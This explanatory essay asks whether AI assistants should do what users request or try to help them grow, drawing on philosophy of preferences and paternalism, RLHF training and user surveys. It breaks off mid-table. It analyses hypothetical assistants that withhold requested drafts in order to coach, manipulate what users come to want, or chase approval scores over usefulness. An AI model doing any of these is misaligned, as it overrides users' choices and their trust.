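# Should AI assistants help users grow or give them what they ask for?

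## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks when someone asks it to in ordinary language. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, say that more than one billion people use standalone AI systems each month. The companies that build these systems have to decide what it means to serve a user well. They can build an assistant that does what each user asks, or one that tries to leave its users more able, better informed and more self-directed, even when a user has asked for something else. Gabriel and Manzini (2024), in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a summary of research at Google DeepMind, point out that assistants' advice and actions could come to influence which goals people pursue and how they develop.

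A person tells their AI assistant that they want to write better. Later, they ask it to write a report that is due in an hour. The assistant could just write the report. It could also add notes explaining why the conclusion comes first and why the background is so short, which the person may or may not read. It could first ask whether they want a full draft or help with their own, which might take half a minute. Or it could offer only hints, so that the person does the writing but might miss the deadline.

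People disagree about this case because the same person sent both messages, presumably sincerely. Someone who sides with today's request will say that the person knows their deadline, their boss and how tired they are, while the assistant mostly does not. Someone who sides with the spring goal will answer that there is always a deadline, and that the person will write no better by next spring if the assistant writes every report.

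*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the conflict using the work of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and anticipated future selves. A system that learns only from a user's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. In the paper's model, stronger anchoring to old preferences made the population worse off, and faster updating could offset part of the damage. For the report-writer, though, faster updating mainly brings the assistant into line with today's request, and the assistant still has no data from the better writer they hoped to become.

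### Three kinds of preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a request, a setting or an answer to a question. A revealed preference is what they seem to want based on their choices, such as what they click on, how long they stay and whether they come back. A reflective preference is what they would still want after thinking it over with good information.

The spring remark and today's request are both stated preferences, so doing what the user says does not settle the case. Suppose the person has also asked for forty finished drafts since spring and skipped every exercise the assistant offered. Their revealed preference is then for finished drafts. Their reflective preference is harder to know. On reflection, they might decide that writing matters to them but this report does not, or that the spring goal was a passing mood. Past behaviour does not show directly which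 they would decide, so anyone trying to follow their reflective preference has to infer it and may be wrong.

Revealed preferences appeal to engineers. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) grants that the data are accessible and that welfare economists have studied the approach well. But people's choices tell us only about the options they actually encounter, and the paper considers satisfying revealed preferences at best a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the long study behind the Google DeepMind summary, adds that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted to what they think they can get. For example, someone who has been told for years that they cannot write may stop wanting to.

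*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that received people's written instructions with agents that received a record of their choices, in decisions about risk. On average, the agents given choices matched people's decisions better, and choices on just two well-selected questions were enough to equal the average performance of the written instructions. However, the study measured performance by agreement with people's own choices, which favours revealed preference.

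*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public dataset in which 1,396 people first scored how much they cared about seven qualities of an AI answer, such as factuality and helpfulness, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, tracked the ratings at least as strongly as text measures designed to capture the seven qualities. People who cared about a quality still tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it, and people who explicitly asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. But people's general priorities were a poor guide to which concrete features they would rate highly. None of the seven qualities concerns whether the reader learned anything. The data also date from late 2023 and include a median of six conversations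 per person, so they provide limited evidence about any one individual.

### Growth, wellbeing and paternalism

Growth means a lasting gain in a person's abilities, understanding or self-direction that remains when the assistant is absent. If someone writes excellent reports with an assistant, whether they have grown depends on how well they could write without it. Researchers therefore measure growth by giving people a task to do without the assistant.

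*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) ran such a test on metacognitive feedback, which helps learners notice how much of their thinking they hand over to the AI. Participants who received it performed about as well as a control group that had used no AI. This is encouraging for avoiding skill loss, but it doesn't show that people grew more than they would have by themselves, which the paper treats as a further challenge.

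Wellbeing is a different and broader concept. Laukkonen and colleagues draw on research that counts physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing. A person can gain on most of these without becoming more able. Someone whose assistant writes all their reports may get home by six, sleep better and be happier without becoming a better writer. The opposite can happen if the assistant offers only hints, since the person may learn to write well but be miserable for a few months. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models for users' long-run wellbeing. It relies on research that links attention to other people with higher wellbeing, and attention to oneself with depression and anxiety. An assistant built to that standard might well write the report and suggest that the person spend the evening with a friend.

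Both aims invite the charge of paternalism, which involves interfering with a person's choices or information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it: one party does or omits something that interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, the other person has not consented, and the first party does so only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

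Lying is a clear case of interference, and so is withholding information a person has a right to. An assistant that secretly wrote a clumsy draft to make the user revise it would meet all three conditions. Openly offering only hints is harder to classify. The encyclopedia discusses a father who doubts a child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is doubtful that the father interfered with anything. An assistant that declines to write the report resembles this father only if the user has no claim to a draft, and a paying subscriber may well think they have one.

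Consent is equally hard to define. A user who says "I want to write better" has expressed a wish, but has not specifically permitted the assistant to refuse to write drafts. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, where users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher goals, from technocratic imposition, where someone else defines or enforces those goals. Users could give that authorisation by choosing a coach mode, a setting in which the assistant may question them, challenge them or hold back finished answers.

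It also matters what the assistant overrides. In the encyclopedia's terms, a weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their ends, and could appeal to the spring goal. A strong paternalist believes that people's ends can also be mistaken, and might hold back the draft from someone who had never shown any interest in writing.

Three accounts of what an assistant owes its users lead to different answers in the report-writer's case. On the preference-satisfaction account, an assistant serves people well by fulfilling their preferences. On the autonomy account, it must above all protect people's capacity to judge and choose for themselves. On the perfectionist account, developing and exercising human abilities is good for a person whether or not they want it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that assistants should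 instead meet standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate. Those people would still have to decide whether a general-purpose assistant's role includes helping its users grow.

### How approval training works

Whichever account a company favours, its assistant's behaviour comes largely from training, and part of that is approval training. Approval training, usually known technically as reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce the answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher.

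The classic description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text, and fine-tuned it on example answers that contractors had written. It then used human approval to train the model further, in three steps.

1. People compare answers. The team hired 40 contractors, who ranked several answers to the same prompt.
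2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers reflects how likely a person is to prefer one of them. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.
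3. The assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the quantity they maximise is r − λD, where D measures the drift and λ sets how much it counts.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method targets the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Chen and colleagues count such ratings as revealed preferences, because the rater is reacting to concrete answers, but neither label implies that the preferences are reflective. A contractor who sees a request for an urgent report and two answers,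 a finished report and a set of hints, will probably rank the report higher. The contractor can't know about the spring unless the prompt mentions it.

Training practice has changed since 2022. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (revision dated November 2026), describes approval training as one part of a longer process that also includes training on worked examples and on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some products now ask ordinary users for a thumbs up or down, or show them two answers and record which one they pick. AI models do much of the judging, because one human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's judgement costs less than a cent. Developers also have models grade answers against rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a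 museum exhibit. It checks that there are exactly five, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the writing is clear, but no item covers how the answer affects the curator afterwards.

The predicted rating is only a proxy for what developers care about. Lambert describes how, under heavy optimisation, the rating keeps rising while usefulness peaks and then falls, for instance because long, confident answers score well without helping more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues that users may also approve of help that weakens their long-term abilities.

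### What users say they want

A rating records what someone thinks of one answer, but the AI company Anthropic asked users of its assistant, Claude, a wider question for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. During one week of December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude also sorted the transcripts and assigned each person one main wish, based on what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand.

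The largest group, 18.8%, wanted to do better work. "Personal transformation" came next at 13.7%, and "learning & growth" accounted for 8.4%. The last two total 22.1%, and Anthropic describes about a fifth of the visions as being about becoming someone better. That overstates how many people want growth in the strict sense, because personal transformation includes mental health support (21% of the category), physical health (8%) and romantic connection with an AI (5%), which are mostly about wellbeing. The share whose main wish was growth is therefore between 8.4% and 22.1%.

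When asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, 81% of respondents said yes. No single figure measures how many people AI helped to grow. The closest is the 9.9% for whom Anthropic recorded learning as the main thing AI had delivered. For another 6.1%, it was emotional support. These figures don't show that everyone who wanted to learn did so, because the 9.9% may not include all of the 8.4% who wanted to.

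A third of respondents mentioned learning as a benefit at some point in the interview, and 91% of those said they had experienced it in some way. About 17% worried about cognitive atrophy, the loss of skill or independent thought through reliance on AI, and nearly half of those had seen it first-hand. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to have seen it. Among tradespeople, 45% reported learning benefits and only 4% had seen atrophy. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most where people learn by choice. Respondents were also split on how much an assistant should push back, with 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted, a category that includes paternalistic filtering, and 10.8% worried that it is too agreeable.

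The interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worth continuing to use, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which draws on the same interviews, adds that the sample covers only people with personal accounts who chose to respond, and that its measures depend on what they happened to mention. People's reports that they learned something are also weaker evidence of growth than a test without the assistant. The interviews didn't put anyone in the report-writer's position of being offered a finished draft with an hour to go, so they cannot show how many of the people who want to grow would accept hints instead.

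## The case for giving people what they ask for, and its limits

On the preference-satisfaction account, the assistant should write the report because the person asked for it. The deadline is an hour away, and no one else is better placed to decide how the person should spend that hour.

One reason to give people what they ask for is that, as John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859), even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. An assistant has only the person's messages and perhaps some notes from earlier conversations. If it decides that they would gain more from doing the work themselves, it is making that judgment with little knowledge of their life.

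Another reason to give people what they ask for is that a company with a billion users serves people who disagree about what is worth being good at. Some want to write well, and others see reports as a chore that machines should do. If the company steers both groups towards writing practice, it takes a side among its customers on a matter where it has no special authority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against the preference-satisfaction account but raises a similar concern on a larger scale. It predicts that a single system built to optimise everyone's preferences would probably end up imposing its creators' values.

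Finally, a request is a clear standard for judging an assistant. A user who asks for a report can see within minutes whether it covers what they asked for. It takes months to find out whether they have grown, and the company would probably be the one measuring it. A company judged on users' growth instead of their requests can also excuse a slow or unhelpful answer by calling it teaching.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises preference-based alignment but accepts that matching preferences can work in narrow settings where people know how to trade one thing against another. Its examples are buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. The first two are convincing, but homework is an odd choice because a pupil can know exactly how much detail they want in a correct answer and still learn nothing from it.

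### Actual, informed and mistaken preferences

The simplest version of the account counts the desires people actually have, which leaves the assistant little to decide beyond what the user's words mean. Its weakness is that people often want things because of false beliefs. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. The best treatment is medicine A, and B would do nothing for him, so giving him B would satisfy his actual preference but leave him ill.

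An assistant can often deal with such a case using very little discretion, by telling Ron about A and letting him choose again. Cases are harder when the person won't read the explanation, has no time for it, or would need years of experience to understand it.

For those cases, philosophers have turned to informed desires. Peter Railton proposed the best-known version in 1986, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a philosophy blog post, quotes it. Railton imagines an actual person, A, becoming A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of their own constitution, abilities, circumstances and history. The question is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position, not what A+ wants for themselves. For example, A+ has no use for a writing lesson because they already know everything, but A may badly need one.

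This solves Ron's problem, because A+ knows which medicine works. It also allows a person to be wrong about their own good. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton thinks natural facts determine what is good for someone, independently of anyone's opinion. If so, someone else could in principle know a person's interests better than they do.

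An assistant that adopts this version has to guess what A+ would say. A+ might know that the report-writer would come to love writing after two years of practice, or that they would give up in a month and feel worse, but the assistant doesn't know which is true. Two companies could build in opposite guesses and both say they were serving the user's own desires. Critics of full-information theories also doubt that the adviser's tastes are relevant. If A is a labourer who left school early and A+ has known the joy of proving difficult theorems, A+'s enthusiasm for mathematics may not be good evidence of what a good life for A would be. Railton's wording helps, because A+ must advise A as A is, but A may still be unable to acquire a desire that depends on experiences A has never had.

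Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He considers their actual preferences mistaken when they conflict with the informed ones, and counts only informed preferences towards the person's utility. He also excludes spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or a taste someone has talked themselves into because it is fashionable. Philosophers sometimes call this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences.

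Harsanyi tries to let people decide for themselves which of their preferences should count. If a drug addict thinks carefully and concludes that they would be better off without the drug, they have an informed preference for quitting, even if they keep giving in. Seeking medical help is a sign that they mean it. But if they think just as carefully and decide to carry on, Harsanyi says we have to accept that too. He mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred pain to a clouded mind.

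But Harsanyi admits that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. Someone has to infer them, and the report-writer's two messages can be read either way. An assistant could treat the request for a draft as a lapse and the spring goal as the considered preference. Or it could treat the spring goal as spurious, something people say because wanting to write well sounds admirable. Under the theory, the assistant should ask for the person's careful judgement, which is good advice when there is time. With an hour left, the assistant has to supply that judgement itself, which gives it most of the discretion the theory was supposed to deny it.

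### Preferences that shrink to fit

Better information does not always correct an adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised the same problem in their work on poverty and the position of women. When people have learned to expect very little, a policy that satisfies their preferences can leave their circumstances unchanged.

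A user who has given up on writing in this way may ask for finished drafts without regret, and their request looks exactly like one from someone who has never cared about writing. There may be no false belief for the assistant to correct, because the user may know that adults can learn to write and just not want to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the related point that a new preference is in a sense better informed when it comes from learning something, but not when it comes from adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment. In the second case, the assistant needs some other reason to favour the old preference or the new one.

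But people also adapt sensibly. A fifty-year-old who no longer hopes to play professional football has not suffered an injustice. The philosopher Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of the preference separates the good ones from the bad. An assistant that treated every modest wish as a sign of damage would usually be wrong and would insult its users.

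This objection shows that satisfying a preference doesn't always make someone better off, but not that an assistant can tell which people this applies to. It therefore gives the assistant a reason to mention once that help with writing is available, and a much weaker reason to hold back the draft.

### Wanting something one cannot yet value

Suppose instead that the spring remark was sincere but vague. The person senses something good about writing well but can't say what it is. If the assistant asks why they want to write well, they might say that their boss would take them more seriously, which is true but not really the reason.

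The philosopher Agnes Callard describes this condition in *Aspiration* (2018). An aspirant is trying to acquire a value that they only partly grasp. For example, a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music can't yet hear what makes it worth the effort. Callard thinks the student still acts rationally, on what she calls proleptic reasons. The student is pursuing a value they will understand properly only later, and in the meantime they may rely on a substitute motive, such as wanting a good mark.

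L. A. Paul is more pessimistic about this kind of choice. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses choices, such as whether to have a child, that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Before choosing, people can't know what the outcome will be like for them, and afterward they will judge it by different standards. Asking what they would prefer with full information does not help, because they can get that information only from the experience.

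A defender of preference satisfaction can reply that an aspiration is itself a preference and that the assistant should count it, but this leaves open how much it should count. An assistant that weighs preferences by how clearly users state them, or how often they act on them, will give an aspiration very little weight against a precise request with a deadline. The good writer a user hopes to become would give it a lot of weight, but the user will become that writer only if the help works.

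An assistant that helps someone pursue an aspiration may also have helped to form it. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that AI is joining books, films and advertisements as a source of people's ideas about what to aim for. AI's influence is stronger than theirs because its outputs are designed to feel relevant to the individual. It is also less public, so other people have less chance to question it.

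### When the assistant changes the preference

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the general point that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated requests are not necessarily evidence of a fixed preference. Someone who asks for a finished draft forty times may have wanted finished drafts all along, or may have come to expect them because the assistant kept providing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that judging a system by whether it satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish one that respects people from one that succeeds by shaping what they come to want.

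*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this. In its opening example, a user called Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

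The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of choices in which each action earns a score and changes the situation. The scoring rule is usually fixed, but Carroll and colleagues make it depend on a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action a in situation s leads to a new situation s′ and a new θ. The score is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can score well with one θ and badly with another. Someone therefore has to choose which θ to use when defining what the assistant should maximise. Scoring each step by the person's state at that step gives the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) over all steps t. Scoring every step by their state at the start replaces θ_t with θ_0 in each term.

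An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Someone has one report to write each week for ten weeks, and the assistant must either draft every report or coach the person through every one. The person starts out as a busy self, who scores a week of drafts at +1 and a week of coaching at −2. A week of coaching turns them into a writer self, who scores coaching at +2 and drafts at −1. If the assistant drafts, they stay busy. Suppose also that drafting on request counts as the default, meaning what happens when the assistant exerts no influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, which give these results:

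| Standard | Whose scores count | Draft | Coach | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self that exists each week | 10 | 16 | Coach |
| Final | The self that exists at the end | 10 | 20 | Coach |
| Initial | The self that exists at the start | 10 | −20 | Draft |
| Natural shifts | The selves that would have existed under the default | 10 | −20 | Draft |
| Constrained real-time | The self that exists each week, with no influence allowed | 10 | Ruled out | Draft |
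| Myopic | The current self, for this week only | 1 | −2 | Draft |
| Privileged | One self that the designer picks | 10 (busy) or −10 (writer) | −20 (busy) or 20 (writer) | Depends on the pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self must find the course at least as good as the default | Allowed | Ruled out | Draft |

The real-time result also depends on the project's length. Over three weeks, drafting wins 3 to 2, because the writer self's approval doesn't have time to make up for the bad first week. The real-time and final standards compare scores from different selves as if they were on the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute whether that makes sense, and either self could win by reporting bigger numbers.

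The cautious standards depend on the default instead. Suppose the default is having no assistant. The person writes alone, which the busy self scores at −3 a week and the writer self at +1, and a week of writing alone turns them into the writer self, just as coaching does. Under natural shifts, drafting now scores −8 and coaching 16. The constrained standard rules out drafting because it would keep the person from changing as they otherwise would. Unambiguous desirability also favors coaching, because both selves prefer it to writing alone, while the writer self prefers writing alone to drafts. So three of the eight standards switch from drafting to coaching, though the person and the help are the same. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the default is hard to determine in practice. In an example about clickbait, they use ordinary news as the default and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

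The later self's gratitude is not enough reason for a growth-minded company to adopt the final standard, as two of the paper's examples show. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad and wants it to nudge her in future. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but once the system has shown him some, he wants them all the time. Many people would approve of what happens to Diana, but few would approve of what happens to Bob. The two cases are mathematically identical in the model, including their scores, so any formula that lets the assistant coach Diana also lets it turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To tell them apart, a designer needs another criterion, such as whether the change is an improvement or whether the person agreed to the process.

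Always deferring to the earlier self is not safe either. Carroll and colleagues borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that follows this initial standard pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it even after he comes to hate the life. Holding the report-writer to the spring goal indefinitely would risk a similar result.

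Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk bad influence or are too cautious to be very useful, and that a neat solution may not exist. Their examples are deliberately tiny and assume that the designer already knows how every possible self would score everything, so a real assistant would have a harder time. The model also cannot directly represent a preference about which self to become. That is a serious gap here, because "I want to write better" can be such a preference.

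Someone who favors giving users what they ask for could try a different design. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that an assistant built to maximize its total score across all requests has a reason to talk users into requests that are easier to satisfy. It suggests building systems that try to do well at whatever task they have, but do not rank one set of tasks above another. Such an assistant would write a report as well as it could, without preferring that the next request be for a draft or a lesson. This would remove the motive for manipulation, although the paper says that nobody yet knows how to engineer such a system at scale. Users could still change as a side effect of getting what they ask for.

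### Norms for the role of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues, argues that an assistant should meet the standards of its role and treat people's preferences only as evidence of their values, because people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that approval training already works this way to some extent. The contractors who compare answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which are standards for a good assistant, rather than whether they would want it for themselves.

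In the paper's sketch, a good general-purpose assistant would not assume that it knows what someone wants, or that what they want in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would understand that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and would let those values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them. It would also respect other people's interests.

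This describes the report-writer's situation better than any single preference does. It rules out behaviour such as secretly making the draft worse or using flattery to get the person to give up their spring goal, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should write the draft. The assistant has grounds for coaching if values can take priority over requests, but if it should stay neutral about hard choices, it has grounds for asking which kind of help the person wants and then providing it. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses a similar compromise, in which an assistant may suggest new ways of doing things if it gets permission first, but still raises the question of what would make a change in someone's preferences legitimate.

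The proposal still requires someone to set the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and offer no definitive list. If the negotiations they propose fail, they suggest using the norms people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. This has the same problem as Railton's adviser, because someone has to guess the outcome. For now, the company that sells the assistant usually makes that guess.

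When an assistant's behaviour has little effect on anyone but its user, they see no great loss if people fail to agree, because each person can have a system that follows their own goals. Most requests for help with a report seem to be like this. The user's preference then decides what kind of assistant they have, perhaps through a setting, rather than what happens to each report. The exception would be if so many people lost the ability to write unaided that everyone else was worse off, and people would have to negotiate whether that counts as a harm to others.

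## Respecting autonomy, and when help becomes paternalism

People who want assistants to satisfy preferences have trouble saying which of a person's preferences should count. On the autonomy account, the person decides. So in the report-writer's case, a company has to ask what would leave the writer in charge, not what would be best for them. That is hard to answer when the writer wants both the draft and the practice.

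### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this kind of conflict in 1971, and course notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. People can want a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients, but has no wish to take the drug. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

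Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One takes the drug despite wanting not to act on the craving, and can meaningfully say that the force moving them to take it is not their own. The other has no such objection, because they have never considered whether they want to act on the craving.

The report-writer might want to act on their wish to write well when a deadline comes, but never manage to. They would then resemble the unwilling addict, and an assistant that writes a fortieth draft for them would be helping them act on the desire they are fighting. Or, like the doctor, they might want to know what it is like to care about prose without planning to write any. They might also fully endorse today's request, because they want to write better but think an urgent report is a bad place to practise. The assistant would have to ask which is true.

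Carroll and colleagues' model could not directly represent a person's preference about which self to become. Frankfurt's concept of second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have, covers such preferences, but he gives no way to measure them.

### Why autonomy can favour growth but not impose it

Later philosophers have added to Frankfurt's idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts their requirements for autonomy into two families. Competence conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require a person's desires and values to be in some sense their own, which often means the person can reflect on and endorse them. A cult member may reason very well from values the leader planted, while someone whose values are entirely their own may know too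 little to act on them.

If endorsing a trait means approving of it, endorsement is a demanding test, because most people dislike some traits that they still consider part of who they are. A user who complains about always leaving reports to the last minute may just be describing themselves, and an assistant shouldn't take the complaint as permission to step in.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself, and any plausible definition has to include most adults. It protects people from unchecked paternalism, and bad writers have it too. Ideal autonomy is a goal that few people, if any, reach.

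Growth can bring people closer to the ideal of autonomy. Someone who can't judge a report can't tell whether the assistant's draft commits them to a claim they would reject, and someone who has never learned to write has no real choice between writing and delegating. An assistant that cares about autonomy therefore has a reason to offer teaching, but the user already has basic autonomy and so decides whether to accept. This reason applies only to skills that help people run their lives, such as checking a source or noticing a bad argument. Learning calligraphy may be worthwhile, but it mostly doesn't help with that.

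Some people would go further and restrict a person's autonomy now to give them more of it later. John Stuart Mill used this argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. If autonomy is a quantity to maximise, an AI company could use the same argument to justify refusing to write drafts for users. But someone who accepts a draft can still decide to write the next report themselves, whereas a slave loses nearly all power to choose. Kantian philosophers would also object that respecting someone's choices is different from trying to produce as many good choosers as possible.

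Psychologists use the word autonomy a little differently. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people everywhere need autonomy, competence (the sense of being effective) and relatedness (the sense of being close to others) to be well motivated and to thrive. Deci and Ryan define autonomy as acting willingly, for reasons one accepts, so people can be autonomous while relying on others. A manager who happily delegates every report can still have all three needs met.

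The theory gives a practical reason not to impose growth, because pressure may weaken the motivation that learning depends on. In a small experiment published in 1971, Deci paid one group of students for each puzzle they solved during the second of three sessions. When the payment stopped, they tended to spend less of their free time on the puzzles than they had at first. Later researchers disputed how widely this effect holds, and Deci was studying payment rather than refusal to help. The theory's measures of competence also often record how capable people feel, and someone with forty polished drafts in their name may feel very capable without having learned to write them.

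### What makes an interference paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism sets out three conditions for it, and two details matter for AI assistants. People can fail to consent without objecting, so a company can treat users paternalistically without their noticing. The user's own good must also be the only motive, so a company that gives hints instead of full reports because hints cost less to generate is not being paternalistic, though it may be wrong for other reasons. Dworkin recognises that motives are often mixed, and a company could easily have both.

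Philosophers also disagree about when paternalism is justified. Mill described a person about to cross a damaged bridge. Suppose nobody can warn them because they don't speak the language. A soft paternalist, in the sense Joel Feinberg made standard, would stop them long enough to find out whether they know about the danger, and would let them go if they know and still want to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop them anyway. An assistant takes the soft approach if it asks, "You wanted to practise, so shall I write this one?" and accepts the answer. Refusing after a clear and informed yes would be hard paternalism.

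Weak paternalists think it can be legitimate to interfere when someone is mistaken about the means to their ends, while strong paternalists extend this to mistakes about the ends themselves. In Dworkin's example, one person jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, and another because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. A weak paternalist may restrain only the first. A user who thinks that reading finished drafts will teach them to write as well as practice would has a false belief about means, which the assistant can correct. A user who knows they'll learn little but would rather have the evening free doesn't have that false belief.

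The political philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism is wrong because of the judgement behind it. A paternalist treats another adult as unable to advance their own interests effectively, and so fails to treat them as a free and equal citizen. This can happen even when nobody restricts the person's options, so on Quong's view an unrequested grammar lesson may wrong the user.

One reply is that the judgement may be true. The philosopher Peter de Marneffe points out that everyone makes mistakes about their own good, so acting on the belief that someone has made one doesn't imply that they are stupid. People also don't have to be equally good at planning to have equal moral status. This seems right, but a version of Quong's worry remains, because people care how others see them. If an assistant gave hints only to users whose prose it rated as poor, those users would soon work out why.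 Giving everyone hints would avoid singling anyone out, but would annoy the people who already write well. A coach mode avoids both problems because users choose whether to turn it on.

### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed helping people while leaving them free to choose. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people predictably behave differently, but it forbids nothing and leaves financial incentives much as they were. A cafeteria might put the fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. An assistant might display "help me write this" above "write this for me". Thaler and Sunstein's aim, as quoted by the economist Robert Sugden, is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

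Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of this standard, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) concedes some ambiguity and distinguishes three kinds of cases. In the first, people already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them act on it. In the second, the nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

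Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, reproduces Sunstein's example of Mary, who was automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover and prefers to keep it. Had she started with an expensive plan, she might have preferred that, so the designer can't rely on her judgement to choose the default. Similarly, the report-writer may be grateful for whichever they got, a year of drafts or a year of coaching.

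Secrecy is another problem. Cafeteria customers can see the fruit but may not know that someone put it there to influence them. Dworkin mentions a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which telling people about a default and its purpose did not weaken its effect. If the same is true of assistants, companies can disclose how they steer users with little loss of effect.

### Six behaviours compared

The table applies these ideas to six things an assistant might do to encourage growth. Even the gentlest can go wrong. Sunstein (2017) argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often don't want to choose, and that making them do so overrides that wish.

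| Behaviour | Does it interfere with the user? | When is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about goals first | Barely, if the user can skip the question | When the assistant won't start without an answer because it thinks reflection is good for the user |
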